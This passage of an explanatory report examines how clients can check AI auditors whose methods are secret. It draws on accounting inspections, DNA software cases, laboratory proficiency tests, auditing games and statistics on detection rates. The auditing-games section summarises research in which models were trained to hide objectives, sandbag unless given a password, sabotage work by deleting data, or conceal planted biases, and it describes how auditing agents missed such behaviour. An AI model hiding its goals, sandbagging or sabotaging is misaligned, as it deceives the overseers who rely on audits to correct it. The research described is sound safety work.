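In 2025 PCAOB staff examined parts of 780 audits and inspected 143 firms. Jha (2026), in *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025*, gives the share of inspected audits that lacked enough evidence:

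| Firms | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All inspected firms | 38% | 23% |
| The Big Four in the US | 20% | 8% |
| Other US firms outside the global networks, more than 100 clients | 52% | 18% |
| Other US firms outside the global networks, 100 clients or fewer | 53% | 32% |
| Non-US members of global networks | 24% | 26% |
| Other non-US firms | 76% | 58% |

Inspectors deliberately choose audits that are more likely to be deficient, so the 23% deficiency rate can't be applied to all audits. Suppose a firm does 1,000 audits, of which 100 are risky. If 30% of the risky audits and 5% of the others are deficient, the true rate is 7.5%. An inspector who picks 48 risky audits and 12 ordinary ones will find about 15 deficient audits out of 60, or 25%.

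Those proportions are close to the real ones at Deloitte, where inspectors picked 48 audits for their risk and 12 at random, and a special team chose the other four. All three deficient audits were among the 48. The lack of deficiencies in the 12 random audits is only mildly reassuring, because if one in five of Deloitte's audits were deficient, 12 random picks would all be clean about 7% of the time. Inspectors also read only parts of each audit and may miss deficiencies elsewhere, which could make the deficiency rate look too low.

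The fall between 2024 and 2025 is controversial. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) calculates that if earlier trends had continued, the Big Four's rate in 2025 would have been between 14% and 17%, not 8%. EY's rate fell from 37% in 2023 to 28% in 2024 and 5% in 2025. Over the same period, the Securities and Exchange Commission replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members, cut its budget and required it to reduce its staff. The post suggests that the board or the Commission removed findings after firms objected, but calls this speculation. The PCAOB's chairman says his staff are working out what produced the results.

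Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* reports that regulators around the world had findings in 35% of the audits they inspected, up from 34% a year earlier. American firms may really have improved while others didn't, or their inspectors may have become more lenient. An outsider can't tell which, because the law keeps the draft reports and the firms' objections secret. An inspection scheme for AI auditors could avoid this problem by publishing how many findings were in the draft and how many the inspector later dropped.

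### Whether inspection improves audits

The effect of inspection is hard to measure in the US because every auditor of a public company is subject to it. Foreign companies that register with the Securities and Exchange Commission also need auditors who are subject to PCAOB inspection, but some governments refused to let the inspectors in. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared auditors in those countries with auditors whom the PCAOB could inspect.

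Auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might go out of business. Their clients more often reported serious weaknesses in financial controls and showed fewer signs of manipulating their earnings. The two groups of auditors did not visibly differ before the PCAOB's inspections began, which makes it less likely that the countries that allowed inspections had better auditors all along. The effect also appeared in countries that already had their own audit regulator.

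These measures are indirect, and one is doubtful. Aobdia used confidential PCAOB records to compare common measures of audit quality with what inspectors found in 3,997 cases between 2003 and 2012. Audits in which the auditor warned that the client might not survive were more likely to be deficient, perhaps because auditors treat the warning as a disclaimer and do less work. A common sign of manipulated earnings was associated with deficient audits, so that part of Lamoreaux's evidence is more reliable.

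In Aobdia's study, all the public measures together explained only 6% to 15% of the variation in whether inspectors found a deficiency. Most of what inspectors learned from the working papers was therefore missing from public data, which matters to anyone judging a secret method from outside.

Inspection also seems to change how auditors behave. According to Kellogg Insight's *Audit Regulations Meant to Curb Accounting Scandals Are Working, Mostly*, Aobdia found that auditors put in more hours after a serious finding, even on uninspected audits by the same office or partner. *Insights into auditor public oversight boards* concludes that most of the evidence points to better audits, though nearly all of it comes from the PCAOB.

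The benefit of an inspection depends on people not knowing in advance what will be checked. *The Effect of Audit Firm Internal Inspections on Auditor Effort* examines accounting firms' checks on their own staff, which are often predictable. Teams concentrated their effort on the audits the firm later picked, and after a good rating they returned to their earlier level of effort. KPMG hired people from the PCAOB, obtained confidential lists of the audits its inspectors were going to examine, and had staff improve the working papers in advance. In 2019 KPMG agreed to pay a $50 million penalty for this and for cheating on training exams.

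### DNA software and the case of Corey Pickett

Inspectors who review accountants' work can compare working papers with published auditing standards. DNA software is closer to a proprietary AI audit because much of its method is in the vendor's own code.

A swab from a gun may carry traces of DNA from three or four people, too faint and too mixed for an analyst to separate. Programs such as TrueAllele and STRmix calculate how well two explanations fit the data:

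*likelihood ratio = probability of the data if the suspect contributed DNA ÷ probability of the data if an unknown person did instead*

A ratio of one million is powerful evidence against the suspect, but a jury can't check it by looking at the swab.

Prosecutors in Hudson County, New Jersey, charged Corey Pickett with murder and wanted to use an analysis by the program TrueAllele of DNA from a gun and a ski mask. His lawyers asked to see the source code. Cybergenetics, which makes TrueAllele, considered the code a trade secret and pointed to its validation studies, in which analysts run the program on mixtures of DNA from known people. Its founder, Mark Perlin, calculated that one person would need eight and a half years to read the program's 170,000 lines at ten lines an hour. The company offered a supervised viewing, but the reviewer could take only handwritten notes. Forensic Magazine's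 *Corey Pickett Case Puts New Jersey Courts and TrueAllele Head-to-Head* reports that the trial court, like courts in other states, protected the code.

The appeals court reversed that decision in *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021). It wrote that software is "not immune from error" and held that a defendant who shows a particular need for the code can have an independent expert examine it before the judge decides whether to admit the evidence. The expert can also see the records of the program's design, testing and bugs. A protective order stops the expert from disclosing the vendor's secrets.

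The Cyberlaw Clinic welcomed the ruling in *Victory for Transparency in Probabilistic Genotyping Case* (2021). It had argued for that outcome in a brief for the non-profit Upturn (2020), asking for review that was adversarial as well as independent, meaning the reviewer should have a reason to look for faults.

### Whether testing can replace reading the code

Prosecutors defended STRmix in a later New Jersey case by arguing that "the sheer volume of ground truth testing truly speaks for itself". They also complained in their brief that most of the defence's experts had never tried the program. The argument is serious because tests on known samples measure whether the program gets the right answer, which is what a court wants to know. A code reviewer may list dozens of untidy passages that never change a result, and can't calculate an error rate by reading the code.

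But tests reveal only the faults they trigger. Suppose a fault affects one case in 2,000, and the vendor tests 1,000 known mixtures. There is a 61% chance that none of the tests triggers the fault, although it would affect about five of the next 10,000 real cases. If the fault appears only in a kind of mixture that the vendor never tested, more tests of the usual kind won't reveal it.

In an earlier New Jersey case, independent reviewers read the code of the Alcotest, a police breath tester, and found an error that could distort the result only if a driver gave a third breath sample instead of the usual two. The review made the machine more trustworthy, and in 2008 the state's highest court allowed police to keep using it, subject to conditions.

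The Forensic Statistical Tool, which New York City's medical examiner developed for its own laboratory, had a worse problem. The city used it in more than 1,300 criminal cases and for about five years refused to let defence experts read the code. In 2016 a federal judge let a defence expert read it, and the expert found an undisclosed function that could drop some of the DNA data from a calculation. A team led by the computer scientist Jeanna Matthews later tested the function on 439 samples from the laboratory's own validation study. It dropped data in 104 of them, and tended to make people who had not contributed DNA look more like contributors. The validation study had not caught this because the laboratory changed the program afterwards. In *State of New Jersey v. Daniel Rochat* (2022), an appeals court overturned a murder conviction because prosecutors had not shown that scientists generally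 accepted the tool or the sensitive laboratory technique used with it.

The evidence about STRmix is less clear. In 2015, authorities in Queensland, Australia, confirmed that a coding error had affected results in 60 criminal cases. STRmix (2021) objected that several briefs in the Pickett case contained false statements about its software, and New Jersey prosecutors accused an expert witness of exaggerating its errors. The prosecutors may be right, because an error that changes a likelihood ratio from two million to one million is unlikely to change a verdict. Even so, the vendor's testing did not catch the error before it affected real cases.

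The vendors' argument would be stronger if outsiders could check the tests. In a 2021 draft review, the US standards agency NIST looked for published evidence on how reliably laboratories interpret DNA mixtures, including with such software. It found too little public data for an independent assessment and encouraged laboratories to release their validation data. Vendors were therefore asking courts to accept secret code based on tests that were partly unpublished.

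An AI auditor's code can fail in similar ways. Suppose a text-encoding bug makes its scoring script discard any résumé with an accented letter in the name. If the auditor's trial data contain only names like Emily and Greg, its tests will never reveal the bug, but a programmer reading the script could spot it in an afternoon. Reading the script would not show how often the auditor misses a biased tool, though. Measuring that requires testing the auditor on tools with known faults. The review time Perlin estimated is less of an obstacle now, because an AI coding agent can quickly make a first pass through 170,000 lines and direct a human reviewer to the suspicious parts. The auditor could run the agent on its own machines to keep the code on its premises.

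### Who could inspect AI auditors

No public body yet routinely inspects AI auditors' working papers the way the PCAOB inspects accountants'. Accreditation assessors see files only within an auditor's accredited scope, and California's register will rely on complaints.

Brundage and colleagues recommend creating an "auditor of auditors" for frontier AI, modelled on the PCAOB. This non-profit could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have final approval of its standards. In the meantime, they want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to pay for public assessments of auditors' work. Because AI auditors have few agreed standards, the inspector would have to check both whether the auditor followed its own written method and whether that method could support the conclusion.

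Accountants who sell AI assurance may already face a weaker check. American accounting firms still review one another's work outside public company audits, and these peer reviews cover SOC 2 reports. A retailer that receives a SOC 2 report on a vendor's AI controls can ask for the accounting firm's latest peer review. It should also ask whether the reviewer looked at any AI work, because a good result may be based entirely on engagements that didn't involve AI.

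### How to arrange an inspection

Until an official inspector exists, a regulator, an insurer or a group of the vendor's clients could hire one. A statistician who knows employment testing and a software engineer might be enough to inspect an auditor of résumé tools. Neither should work for a competitor of the auditor or do business with the auditor or its clients. Those who rely on the auditor should choose the inspectors and pay them a fixed fee. The confidentiality agreement should cover the method and the vendors' data but let the inspectors publish their verdict.

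The auditor's contracts with vendors may forbid it to show the files to anyone. This is a legitimate obstacle, but vendors can remove it by consenting, and a client can make that consent a condition of buying the tool. New contracts should include this consent.

Before the inspectors choose any files, the auditor should give them a complete list of its audits from the past year, including those it abandoned or never reported. It should also deposit dated copies of the working papers with a third party. Otherwise it could revise the files it knows will be inspected, as KPMG did. The inspectors should then pick some files at random and others because they carry more risk, such as those for tools that barely passed, tools that failed at first and passed later, and the auditor's largest clients. They should report the results for the two groups separately.

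A small random sample can reveal widespread carelessness. Suppose the auditor completed 60 audits and 9 of them lack enough evidence. A random sample of ten files will include at least one of the nine 83% of the time, and a sample of five will do so 57% of the time. If only one of the 60 audits is bad, a sample of ten will probably miss it, so the client should insist that the inspectors also read the file behind the report the client received.

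An inspector can repeat much of an AI audit if the auditor has kept its inputs, its code and the tool's answers. This is an advantage over the PCAOB's inspections of financial audits, where staff can't go back and recount a warehouse's stock from last year.

| What to re-run | What a discrepancy could reveal |
| --- | --- |
| Count the records at each stage, from those received to those scored | Applications that the auditor removed without a good reason |
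| Recalculate the score from the saved answers | Bugs, or adjustments that the auditor did not report |
| Have a person regrade a random sample of answers without seeing the original grades | A lenient or erratic grader |
| Run the scoring code on unusual inputs, such as blank fields and accented names | Faults that the auditor's ordinary tests never triggered |
| Submit the same résumés to the same version of the tool | Invented results, or a tool whose answers vary too much for one run to mean anything |
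| Compare the draft report with the published one | Findings that disappeared after the vendor saw them |

If the vendor has replaced the version that the auditor tested, the inspectors can still recalculate everything from the saved answers, but they can't confirm that the tool gave those answers.

The published report can be short and need not reveal the method. It should state how many audits the auditor did, how the inspectors chose their sample, how many conclusions lacked support and in what way, and which requests the auditor refused. It should also include the auditor's reply and the number of draft findings the inspectors withdrew. Vendors can remain anonymous, as companies do in PCAOB reports, which use labels such as "Issuer A". A client could still ask its auditor for more, since accounting firms are allowed to show nonpublic inspection findings to their clients' audit committees.

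An auditor that refuses an inspection may fear that the inspectors will leak its method. The client can offer to let the auditor reject a named inspector for a stated conflict of interest, or to hold the whole inspection at the auditor's office. If the auditor objects to the cost, the client can ask for an inspection of only the file behind the client's own report, which might take a few days. If the auditor still refuses, a regulator should not accept its report as evidence of compliance. The retailer should treat the résumé tool as untested for bias, and spend what it would have paid the inspectors on its own test.

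## Testing the auditor on known faults and against a second auditor

A client can test how well a secret method works, without seeing any of it, by giving the auditor some systems with known faults and some sound ones. The client can then calculate the auditor's detection rate (the share of real faults it finds) and its false alarm rate (the share of sound systems it wrongly reports as faulty). Inspecting the auditor's files can't measure either rate. Makers of DNA software do much the same when they run their programs on DNA mixtures from known people.

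### How laboratories take proficiency tests

Medical and industrial laboratories have taken such tests, called proficiency tests, for decades. An organiser sends the same or similar samples to several laboratories and judges their results against criteria fixed in advance, without needing to know how each laboratory reached its answer. *Interlaboratory Comparative Tests in Ready-Mixed Concrete Quality Assessment* describes how this works under ISO/IEC 17043, the international standard for proficiency testing.

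American clinical laboratories have to take part in proficiency testing if they perform any of a long list of regulated tests. *Proficiency Testing Program Requirements*, from CMS, the federal agency that oversees these laboratories, tells them to treat the samples like a patient's, which means using the same instrument or method, running the test the same number of times, and not sending the sample to another laboratory. Under the federal rules in the eCFR, a laboratory must score at least 80% in each round of bacteriology testing, and it normally scores zero if it doesn't take part.

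One round can't distinguish a good laboratory from a mediocre one. If a round has five samples and four correct results are enough to pass, a laboratory with a 20% chance of error on each sample will still pass about 74% of the time (0.8⁵ + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2).

### Open tests and blind ones

Most of these tests are open, meaning the laboratory knows which samples are test samples. *A novel proficiency test to assess the animal diagnostic investigation process* lists ways laboratories take advantage of this. Some run the test sample several times and report the average, although they would run a routine sample once. Averaging four runs halves the random error, so the score reflects greater precision than customers get. There are also anecdotal reports of laboratories stopping other work and recalibrating their instruments when a test sample arrives.

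Other laboratories get someone else to do the test. A 2021 ruling published by HHS, the US health department, records a laboratory's director as saying that the laboratory had sent all its proficiency samples for certain tests to another laboratory since 2018. The Wadsworth Center, New York State's public health laboratory, warns that a laboratory that does this can lose its certificate for at least a year and that its director can be banned for two years.

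A blind test avoids most of this because the sample looks like ordinary work. Parsons, Reilly and colleagues (2001), in *Evaluation of blood lead proficiency testing*, sent up to 42 certified laboratories the same blood both as a labelled test and disguised as a patient's specimen. The laboratories got 4.5% of the labelled samples unacceptably wrong and 17.7% of the disguised ones. About 60% of laboratories seemed to make a special effort on the labelled samples. Most of the differences were too small to matter to a patient, but anyone who relied on the labelled samples would have underestimated the rate of unacceptable results by a factor of almost four.

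*Assessment of laboratory quality in urine drug testing* (1988) reports a pilot in which 50 commercial laboratories missed more drugs when they didn't know they were being tested. Blind tests are harder to run than announced ones, though, and the organisers had significant difficulty submitting the blind samples.

The Houston Forensic Science Center has run blind tests of its firearms examiners since 2015. Its quality staff fire guns, package the bullets and cartridge cases as the police would, and add these mock cases to the examiners' queue, aiming for about 5% of the usual caseload. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports the first 51 cases. Examiners never matched items from different guns or ruled out a match between items from the same gun, but they called 119 of 386 true matches and 106 of 143 true non-matches inconclusive.

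These examiners therefore made no errors if inconclusive answers aren't counted as errors, yet they failed to rule out the wrong gun 74% of the time. Neuman and colleagues accept inconclusive answers as correct where the evidence is poor, and some of the evidence here was deliberately poor. An AI auditor could get a perfect score the same way, by writing "further testing recommended" whenever a case was hard. Whoever organises a test of auditors has to decide beforehand how to score such answers.

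### Auditing games

AI researchers have their own version of the proficiency test, called the auditing game. One team plants a fault in a model, and another team tries to find it without being told what it is.

In an early example from 2025, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues trained a model to seek high scores from the automated graders used in its training, even where the graders were wrong, and to hide that it was doing so. Three of the four teams that investigated it found the hidden objective. The fourth was the only one without access to the model's internals and training data. This fits the view that auditors need deep access, but only one team lacked it, so the difference could also be due to skill.

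People can play a game like this only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but AI agents can start afresh every time. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that solved the same game in 13% of attempts. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%. The agents depended heavily on tools for reading the model's internals and searching its training data. Anthropic had also used this game to develop the agent, so these rates may overstate its ability. A second agent tried to provoke bad behaviour in hundreds of conversations. It found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but a person had to read its many suspicious transcripts to identify them.

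The UK's AI Security Institute and its partners ran a harder game that also tested for false alarms. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models. It trained two to do badly on certain tests unless a password appeared in the prompt. The other three were sound, but the team could give them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the auditors. The auditing team spent up to 160 person-hours on the models and classified one of the five correctly. It missed one of the two underperformers and accused all three sound models. In a second phase of up to 80 person-hours, the auditors could also train the models. They then caught the underperformer they had missed, but still classified only two of the five correctly, fewer than the average of 2.5 expected from tossing a coin for each model.

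Taylor and colleagues say their sample is too small to give a detection rate, but their result still shows how an auditor could advertise its record misleadingly. If this team had been selling its services, it could have truthfully said after the second phase that it had caught a model hiding its abilities, without mentioning the sound models it had wrongly flagged.

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a blind test of Anthropic's own pre-release audit. The researchers trained three versions of Claude to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data, and added two sound versions. An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts of conversations with the models. The researcher who does this job in Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs, and he judged all five correctly.

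The agent's summary and scores had exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its transcripts contained clear evidence against the other two, including their statements that they meant to do harm, but this got lost when the agent condensed thousands of transcripts into a report. The researcher found it by reading the transcripts with the worst scores. A retailer whose auditor relies on an automated tool should ask whether a person read any of the raw output. The company was also testing itself, and the test was fairly easy because nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide.

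### AuditBench

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is the largest set of planted faults with published detection rates. The researchers planted one of 14 behaviours in each copy of a language model. These include always flattering the user, quietly favouring Russia's interests in discussions of policy, and giving only positive feedback if the model thinks it is talking to an Anthropic researcher. They planted each behaviour in two ways and used two methods of training the model not to confess, which made 56 models.

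An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It ended each investigation with ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and succeeded if any guess was right.

| What the agent could use | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a helper that supplies the start of the model's answer | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus a helper that makes the model write the user's side of the conversation | 53.2% |
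| Chat, plus a helper that gives the model raw text to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus transcripts from a general-purpose testing tool | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus an adjustment to the model's internals meant to make it honest | 22.3% |

None of the three best tool sets examines the model's internals. Tools that do helped on some of the models and slightly hurt on those with the stronger training against confession. This seems to conflict with Marks and colleagues' game, where access to the internals and training data mattered a lot. The difference may be due to how well the agent used its tools. Sheshadri and colleagues found that agents often ignored a useful tool or followed a false lead from it. An auditor that advertises full access to a model may therefore find no more than one that only chats with it.

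The averages also hide large differences between faults, so a single detection rate for "AI faults" would be almost meaningless. With ordinary chat, the agent found an excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but found a habit of agreeing with users who were wrong in only 17. With the general-purpose transcripts, it found the animal welfare concern in 37 runs and the habit of agreeing in 41. Across all tools, the success rate was 51.3% on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest.

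These figures don't measure how often a commercial auditor would detect faults. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and a newer model or an experienced person might do much better. But the scoring was generous. Every model had a fault, the agent knew this, and it could make nine wrong guesses without penalty. A real auditor that listed ten suspected faults for every product wouldn't be much use to the retailer.

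### Whether commercial auditors have taken such a test

No AI assurance firm seems to have published results from a blind test on planted faults run by an outsider. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) describes the closest thing to one, a study by Certisyn, an American company that verifies digital records. Certisyn tested its own instrument on 60 cases covering four types of fault and on 60 clean cases, and the instrument raised no false alarms on the clean ones. Ghanem and Al-Bander like the design, particularly the clean cases, but point out that the study did not measure how well anyone audits AI agents.

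Firms can offer reasons for the gap. A full audit of a planted fault costs as much as any other audit, which is a serious problem for a small firm. There is also no agreed standard set of faults, and a poor result would be useful to competitors. But an auditor with a secret method has more to gain from a test than an open one does, because it could show that its method works without revealing it.

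### How much a perfect score proves

An auditor that finds all 10 planted faults in a test may still have a detection rate below 100%. If it finds each fault with probability *d*, independently of the others, its chance of finding all *n* is *dⁿ*. An auditor with a detection rate of 80% would therefore find all 10 about 11% of the time, while one with a rate of 50% would do so about once in a thousand tests.

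The usual convention is to rule out any rate that would have given a perfect score less than 5% of the time. The lowest rate that survives is

*lowest plausible detection rate = 0.05^(1/n)*

| Planted faults, all found | Lowest detection rate supported at 95% confidence |
| --- | --- |
| 3 | 37% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |

The first row applies to Anthropic's test of its own audit, which found all three saboteurs. That is a good result, but it doesn't rule out a process that would miss more than half of saboteurs in general.

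A few misses lower the bound quickly. An auditor that finds 18 of 20 faults has a measured detection rate of 90%, but its true rate could plausibly be as low as about 72%. For false alarms, the highest plausible rate after a perfect score on *n* sound systems is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). An auditor that clears 10 out of 10 could still have a false alarm rate of 26%. Certisyn's 60 clean cases lower that limit to about 5%.

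### What a clean report is worth

The retailer wants to know something slightly different, which is how likely the résumé tool is to be faulty now that the auditor has passed it. That depends on the detection rate *d*, the false alarm rate *f*, and the share *b* of such tools that have a serious fault to begin with:

*chance of a fault after a clean report = b(1 − d) ÷ [b(1 − d) + (1 − b)(1 − f)]*

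Suppose 30% of tools have a serious fault, and the false alarm rate is 10%. Out of 1,000 tools, 300 are faulty and 700 are sound. An auditor with a detection rate of 60% passes 120 of the faulty tools and 630 of the sound ones, so 120 of its 750 clean reports (16%) are wrong. The table also shows how likely a tool is to be faulty if the auditor fails it.

| Detection rate | Chance of a fault after a clean report | Chance of a fault after a failed audit |
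| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 30% | 30% |
| 60% | 16% | 72% |
| 90% | 4.5% | 79% |

In the first row, the auditor fails 10% of the faulty tools and 10% of the sound ones, so the retailer learns nothing from the audit. The AuditBench agents averaged a 22% success rate on the hardest models. An auditor with that success rate would reduce the risk only from 30% to 27%.

If a retailer knows only that the auditor once found 10 of 10 planted faults, the detection rate could be as low as 74%, so the risk after a clean report could be as high as 11%. If the auditor found 20 of 20, the risk could be as high as about 6%. Either risk may be acceptable for a tool that ranks a few dozen applicants a year. A retailer with thousands of applicants would probably want the larger test.

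The share of faulty tools, *b*, is usually a guess, and it matters as much as the auditor's skill. With a detection rate of 60%, a tool with a clean report still has a 2% chance of being faulty if one tool in 20 is faulty, and a 40% chance if 12 in 20 are. The retailer should try a high and a low guess for *b* and see whether its decision changes.

### Why planted faults may be easier to find

These calculations assume that the auditor finds real faults as often as planted ones, which may well be false. An organiser can only plant faults that somebody has thought of, and an auditor probably looks for the same ones. Suppose the auditor finds 90% of familiar kinds of fault but only 20% of unfamiliar ones, and 70% of real faults are familiar. A test with only familiar faults would give a detection rate of 90%, but the true rate would be 69%, and the risk after a clean report would be 13% rather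 than 4.5%.

An auditor that knows a fault is there will also keep looking until it finds something. In an ordinary audit, it may well stop after a few days without a finding and write a clean report.

Planting a fault can also leave traces. Researchers usually do it by training a model on a narrow set of examples. Sheshadri and colleagues note that this changes a small part of the model in ways that some tools can detect, whereas a fault that developed throughout training might be more spread out. They also found that models trained on documents describing a behaviour were easier to audit than models trained on examples of it.

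*How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) shows that the traces left by training can mislead such tests by making a planted fault either harder or easier to find. Wang and colleagues re-examined 80 published models, each with a learned hidden rule for decisions such as whether to buy a car. The training had damaged the models' general ability to converse, and some answered only yes or no when asked to explain a decision. When the same rules were planted more gently, the models recovered much of this ability, and one tool for reading the models' internals tended to work better on those that recovered most. The original damage had made the rules harder for that tool to find. In another set of models, training on documents left internal traces that revealed the fault.

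Other planted faults are deliberately made harder to find than real ones. The team that prepared the five models for the AI Security Institute was trying to beat the auditors, and Taylor and colleagues think accidental faults may be easier to catch. Bias in a vendor's résumé tool, for example, is unlikely to have been hidden on purpose. The best an organiser can do is plant several kinds of fault in several ways and report the results for each.

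### Setting a test for a résumé auditor

Wang and colleagues also planted faults much like those that worry the retailer. They trained medical models to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis too readily in women, to recommend more aggressive treatment for younger patients, and to give Asian patients lower doses. They checked whether the training had produced each bias by comparing the model's answers on cases with and without the feature meant to trigger it.

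An organiser could do the same with a résumé tool if one vendor lent it a copy. It might make 40 copies, leave 20 unchanged, and plant biases of different kinds and sizes in the rest, such as a small penalty for career breaks, which would mostly affect women, or a large one for attending a women's college. It would check that every planted bias changed the rankings. Then it would agree with the auditor on what counts as finding a bias, for example naming the disadvantaged group, and on how to score a vague warning.

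The 20 untouched copies may share a real bias in the vendor's tool that nobody has noticed, just as Sheshadri and colleagues' base model had quirks of its own. If the auditor reports something unexpected in one of these copies, the organiser should investigate before counting it as a false alarm.

This test would be open, since no auditor normally receives 40 similar tools. A blind test would be slower. If the auditor does 60 audits a year and 5% of them are disguised tests, the share the Houston laboratory aims for, reaching 20 cases would take almost seven years. A sensible compromise is to run one open test to get enough cases, then send a few disguised ones each year to check whether the auditor's ordinary work is as good. The auditor would have to agree in advance to receive disguised cases, without knowing which they are. The organiser should also use new faults each time, for the same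 reason that auditors need new test items.

### Estimating what two auditors missed

Clients who don't have the access to plant faults in a tool can hire two auditors to examine it and compare their findings. Ecologists use the same principle to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some, mark them, put them back, and see how many of the next catch have marks.

Suppose auditor A finds 12 faults in the résumé tool, auditor B finds 10, and 6 of these are the same. A found 6 of B's 10 faults, which suggests that A finds about 60% of whatever is there. If its 12 faults are 60% of the total, the total is 20. In general,

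*estimated total = (A's faults × B's faults) ÷ shared faults*

Together they found 16 different faults (12 + 10 − 6), so about 4 are still in the tool. The client learns this from two lists of findings, without knowing how either auditor works.

With numbers this small, the estimate has a standard error of about three or four faults, so the number still hidden could be anywhere from zero to about ten. False alarms inflate the estimate. If two of the faults that only A reported turn out not to be real, the estimated total falls to about 17 and the number missed to about 3. The client should therefore confirm the findings before calculating the estimate.

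The formula also assumes that the auditors work independently. If A tests only for bias and B only for security holes, they will find almost none of the same faults, and the estimate will be far too high. The more common and more dangerous problem is that both auditors miss the same faults.

### When auditors share their tools

Two auditors may buy the same bank of test résumés, run their tests on the same open-source framework, or use the same AI model to grade the answers. A flaw in any of these will blind them both. Ghanem and Al-Bander give a formula for the result. If the auditors miss a fault with probabilities *p* and *q*, and their misses have a correlation of *ρ*, then

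*chance that both miss = pq + ρ√[p(1 − p)q(1 − q)]*

Suppose each auditor misses 20% of faults. If their misses are independent, the correlation *ρ* is 0 and 4% of faults get past both. If *ρ* is 0.5, 12% get past both (0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16). If *ρ* is 1, the second auditor catches nothing the first missed, and 20% get past both.

Comparing the two auditors' lists underestimates the remaining faults when the auditors tend to miss the same ones. Suppose a system has 100 faults and each auditor finds 80. If their findings are independent, they will share about 64, and the formula correctly gives a total of 100 (80 × 80 ÷ 64). If their misses correlate at 0.5 because they use some of the same tools, they will share about 72, and the formula gives 89. Between them they have found 88, so the client will conclude that about one fault is left when there are actually 12.

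Hiring more auditors of the same kind helps less than one might expect. Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate that *n* auditors with a correlation of *ρ* between each pair are equivalent to only *n* ÷ [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*] independent auditors. At a correlation of 0.5, no number of auditors is equivalent to more than two independent ones. They cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families gave about as much information as two independent votes, which implies a correlation of about 0.44. Those judges were scoring text rather than auditing systems, so the correlation between AI auditors could be quite different, and nobody has measured it.

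Even auditors with nothing in common will miss some of the same faults, because some faults are hard for anyone to find. In a 1986 experiment, Knight and Leveson had 27 versions of a program written separately from one specification, and the versions failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict.

The retailer should therefore treat the estimate of missed faults as a minimum, unless it knows that the auditors divided up the work. It can also ask each auditor which AI models it used, where its test résumés came from, and who or what graded the answers. If the replies match, the retailer might learn more from a simple check of its own than from a third auditor with the same tools. For example, it could swap the names on 500 résumés and count how many rankings change.

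### Why ESG ratings disagree

Auditors can also reach different conclusions about the same thing, as investors have found with ESG ratings, which grade companies on their environmental, social and governance record. The agencies that sell these ratings have long kept parts of their methods private. In *Aggregate Confusion* (2022), Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon compared ratings from six agencies. The correlation between two agencies' ratings averaged 0.54 and ranged from 0.38 to 0.71. For credit ratings from Moody's and S&P, it was 0.92.

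If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.54 means that a company in the top half of one agency's list has about a 68% chance of being in the top half of another's. The chance would be 50% if the ratings were random, and 87% if the two agencies agreed as closely as the credit raters do.

Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories, and traced the disagreement to three sources:

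| Source of disagreement | Share | Example from ESG ratings | Equivalent for the résumé tool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Measurement | 56% | One agency judges labour practices by staff turnover, another by lawsuits | One auditor compares shortlisting rates, another compares average scores |
| Scope | 38% | One agency counts lobbying and another ignores it | One auditor tests for age bias and another doesn't |
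| Weight | 6% | One agency gives more importance to emissions | One auditor lets a good result on sex offset a poor one on ethnicity |

They also found that an agency that rated a company highly in one category tended to rate it highly in others. An analyst's general opinion of a company may be influencing the individual scores, and that influence would be hard to detect from a published list of criteria.

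An agency that published only its weights would have explained very little, since they caused 6% of the disagreement. The EU's regulation on ESG ratings, adopted in 2024 and applied since July 2026, requires more. Agencies that operate in the EU generally need authorisation, and they must publish information about their methods, models and main assumptions. An agency that combines environmental, social and governance factors into one rating must also disclose the weight it gives each. Paying customers and the companies rated are entitled to more detail than the public.

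The regulation doesn't prescribe how agencies measure anything, so their ratings may still differ, but investors should at least be able to see why. It is too soon to know whether investors will use the information, or whether agencies will converge once they can read one another's methods. If they converge by copying, their mistakes will also become more correlated.

When a retailer gets two conflicting reports on its résumé tool, the auditors may have measured different things, and the retailer can rely on the report that matches how it uses the tool. If they measured the same thing in the same way and their results differ by more than chance would explain, at least one of them made a mistake. The retailer can settle the dispute by giving both auditors a copy of the tool in which it has planted a bias. Investors can't use a test to settle disputes over how ethical a company is, because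 there is no agreed right answer.

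## Proving that a hidden test was run as stated

An auditor that does well on planted faults can still cheat on a particular job. Suppose the résumé vendor's auditor reports that it ran 500 secret tests and the tool passed. The auditor could have replaced the hardest tests after the tool failed them, skipped half the tests, or made up some answers. Cryptography offers three ways to expose such cheating without publishing the tests: commitments, attested execution and zero-knowledge proofs.

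### Sealing the tests in advance

A commitment lets an auditor keep its tests secret and later show that it hasn't changed them. The auditor puts the tests through a hash function, a public formula that turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, and publishes the string before testing begins. Anyone who later receives the file can put it through the same formula and compare the result with the published string. If the auditor has changed even a comma, the two won't match.

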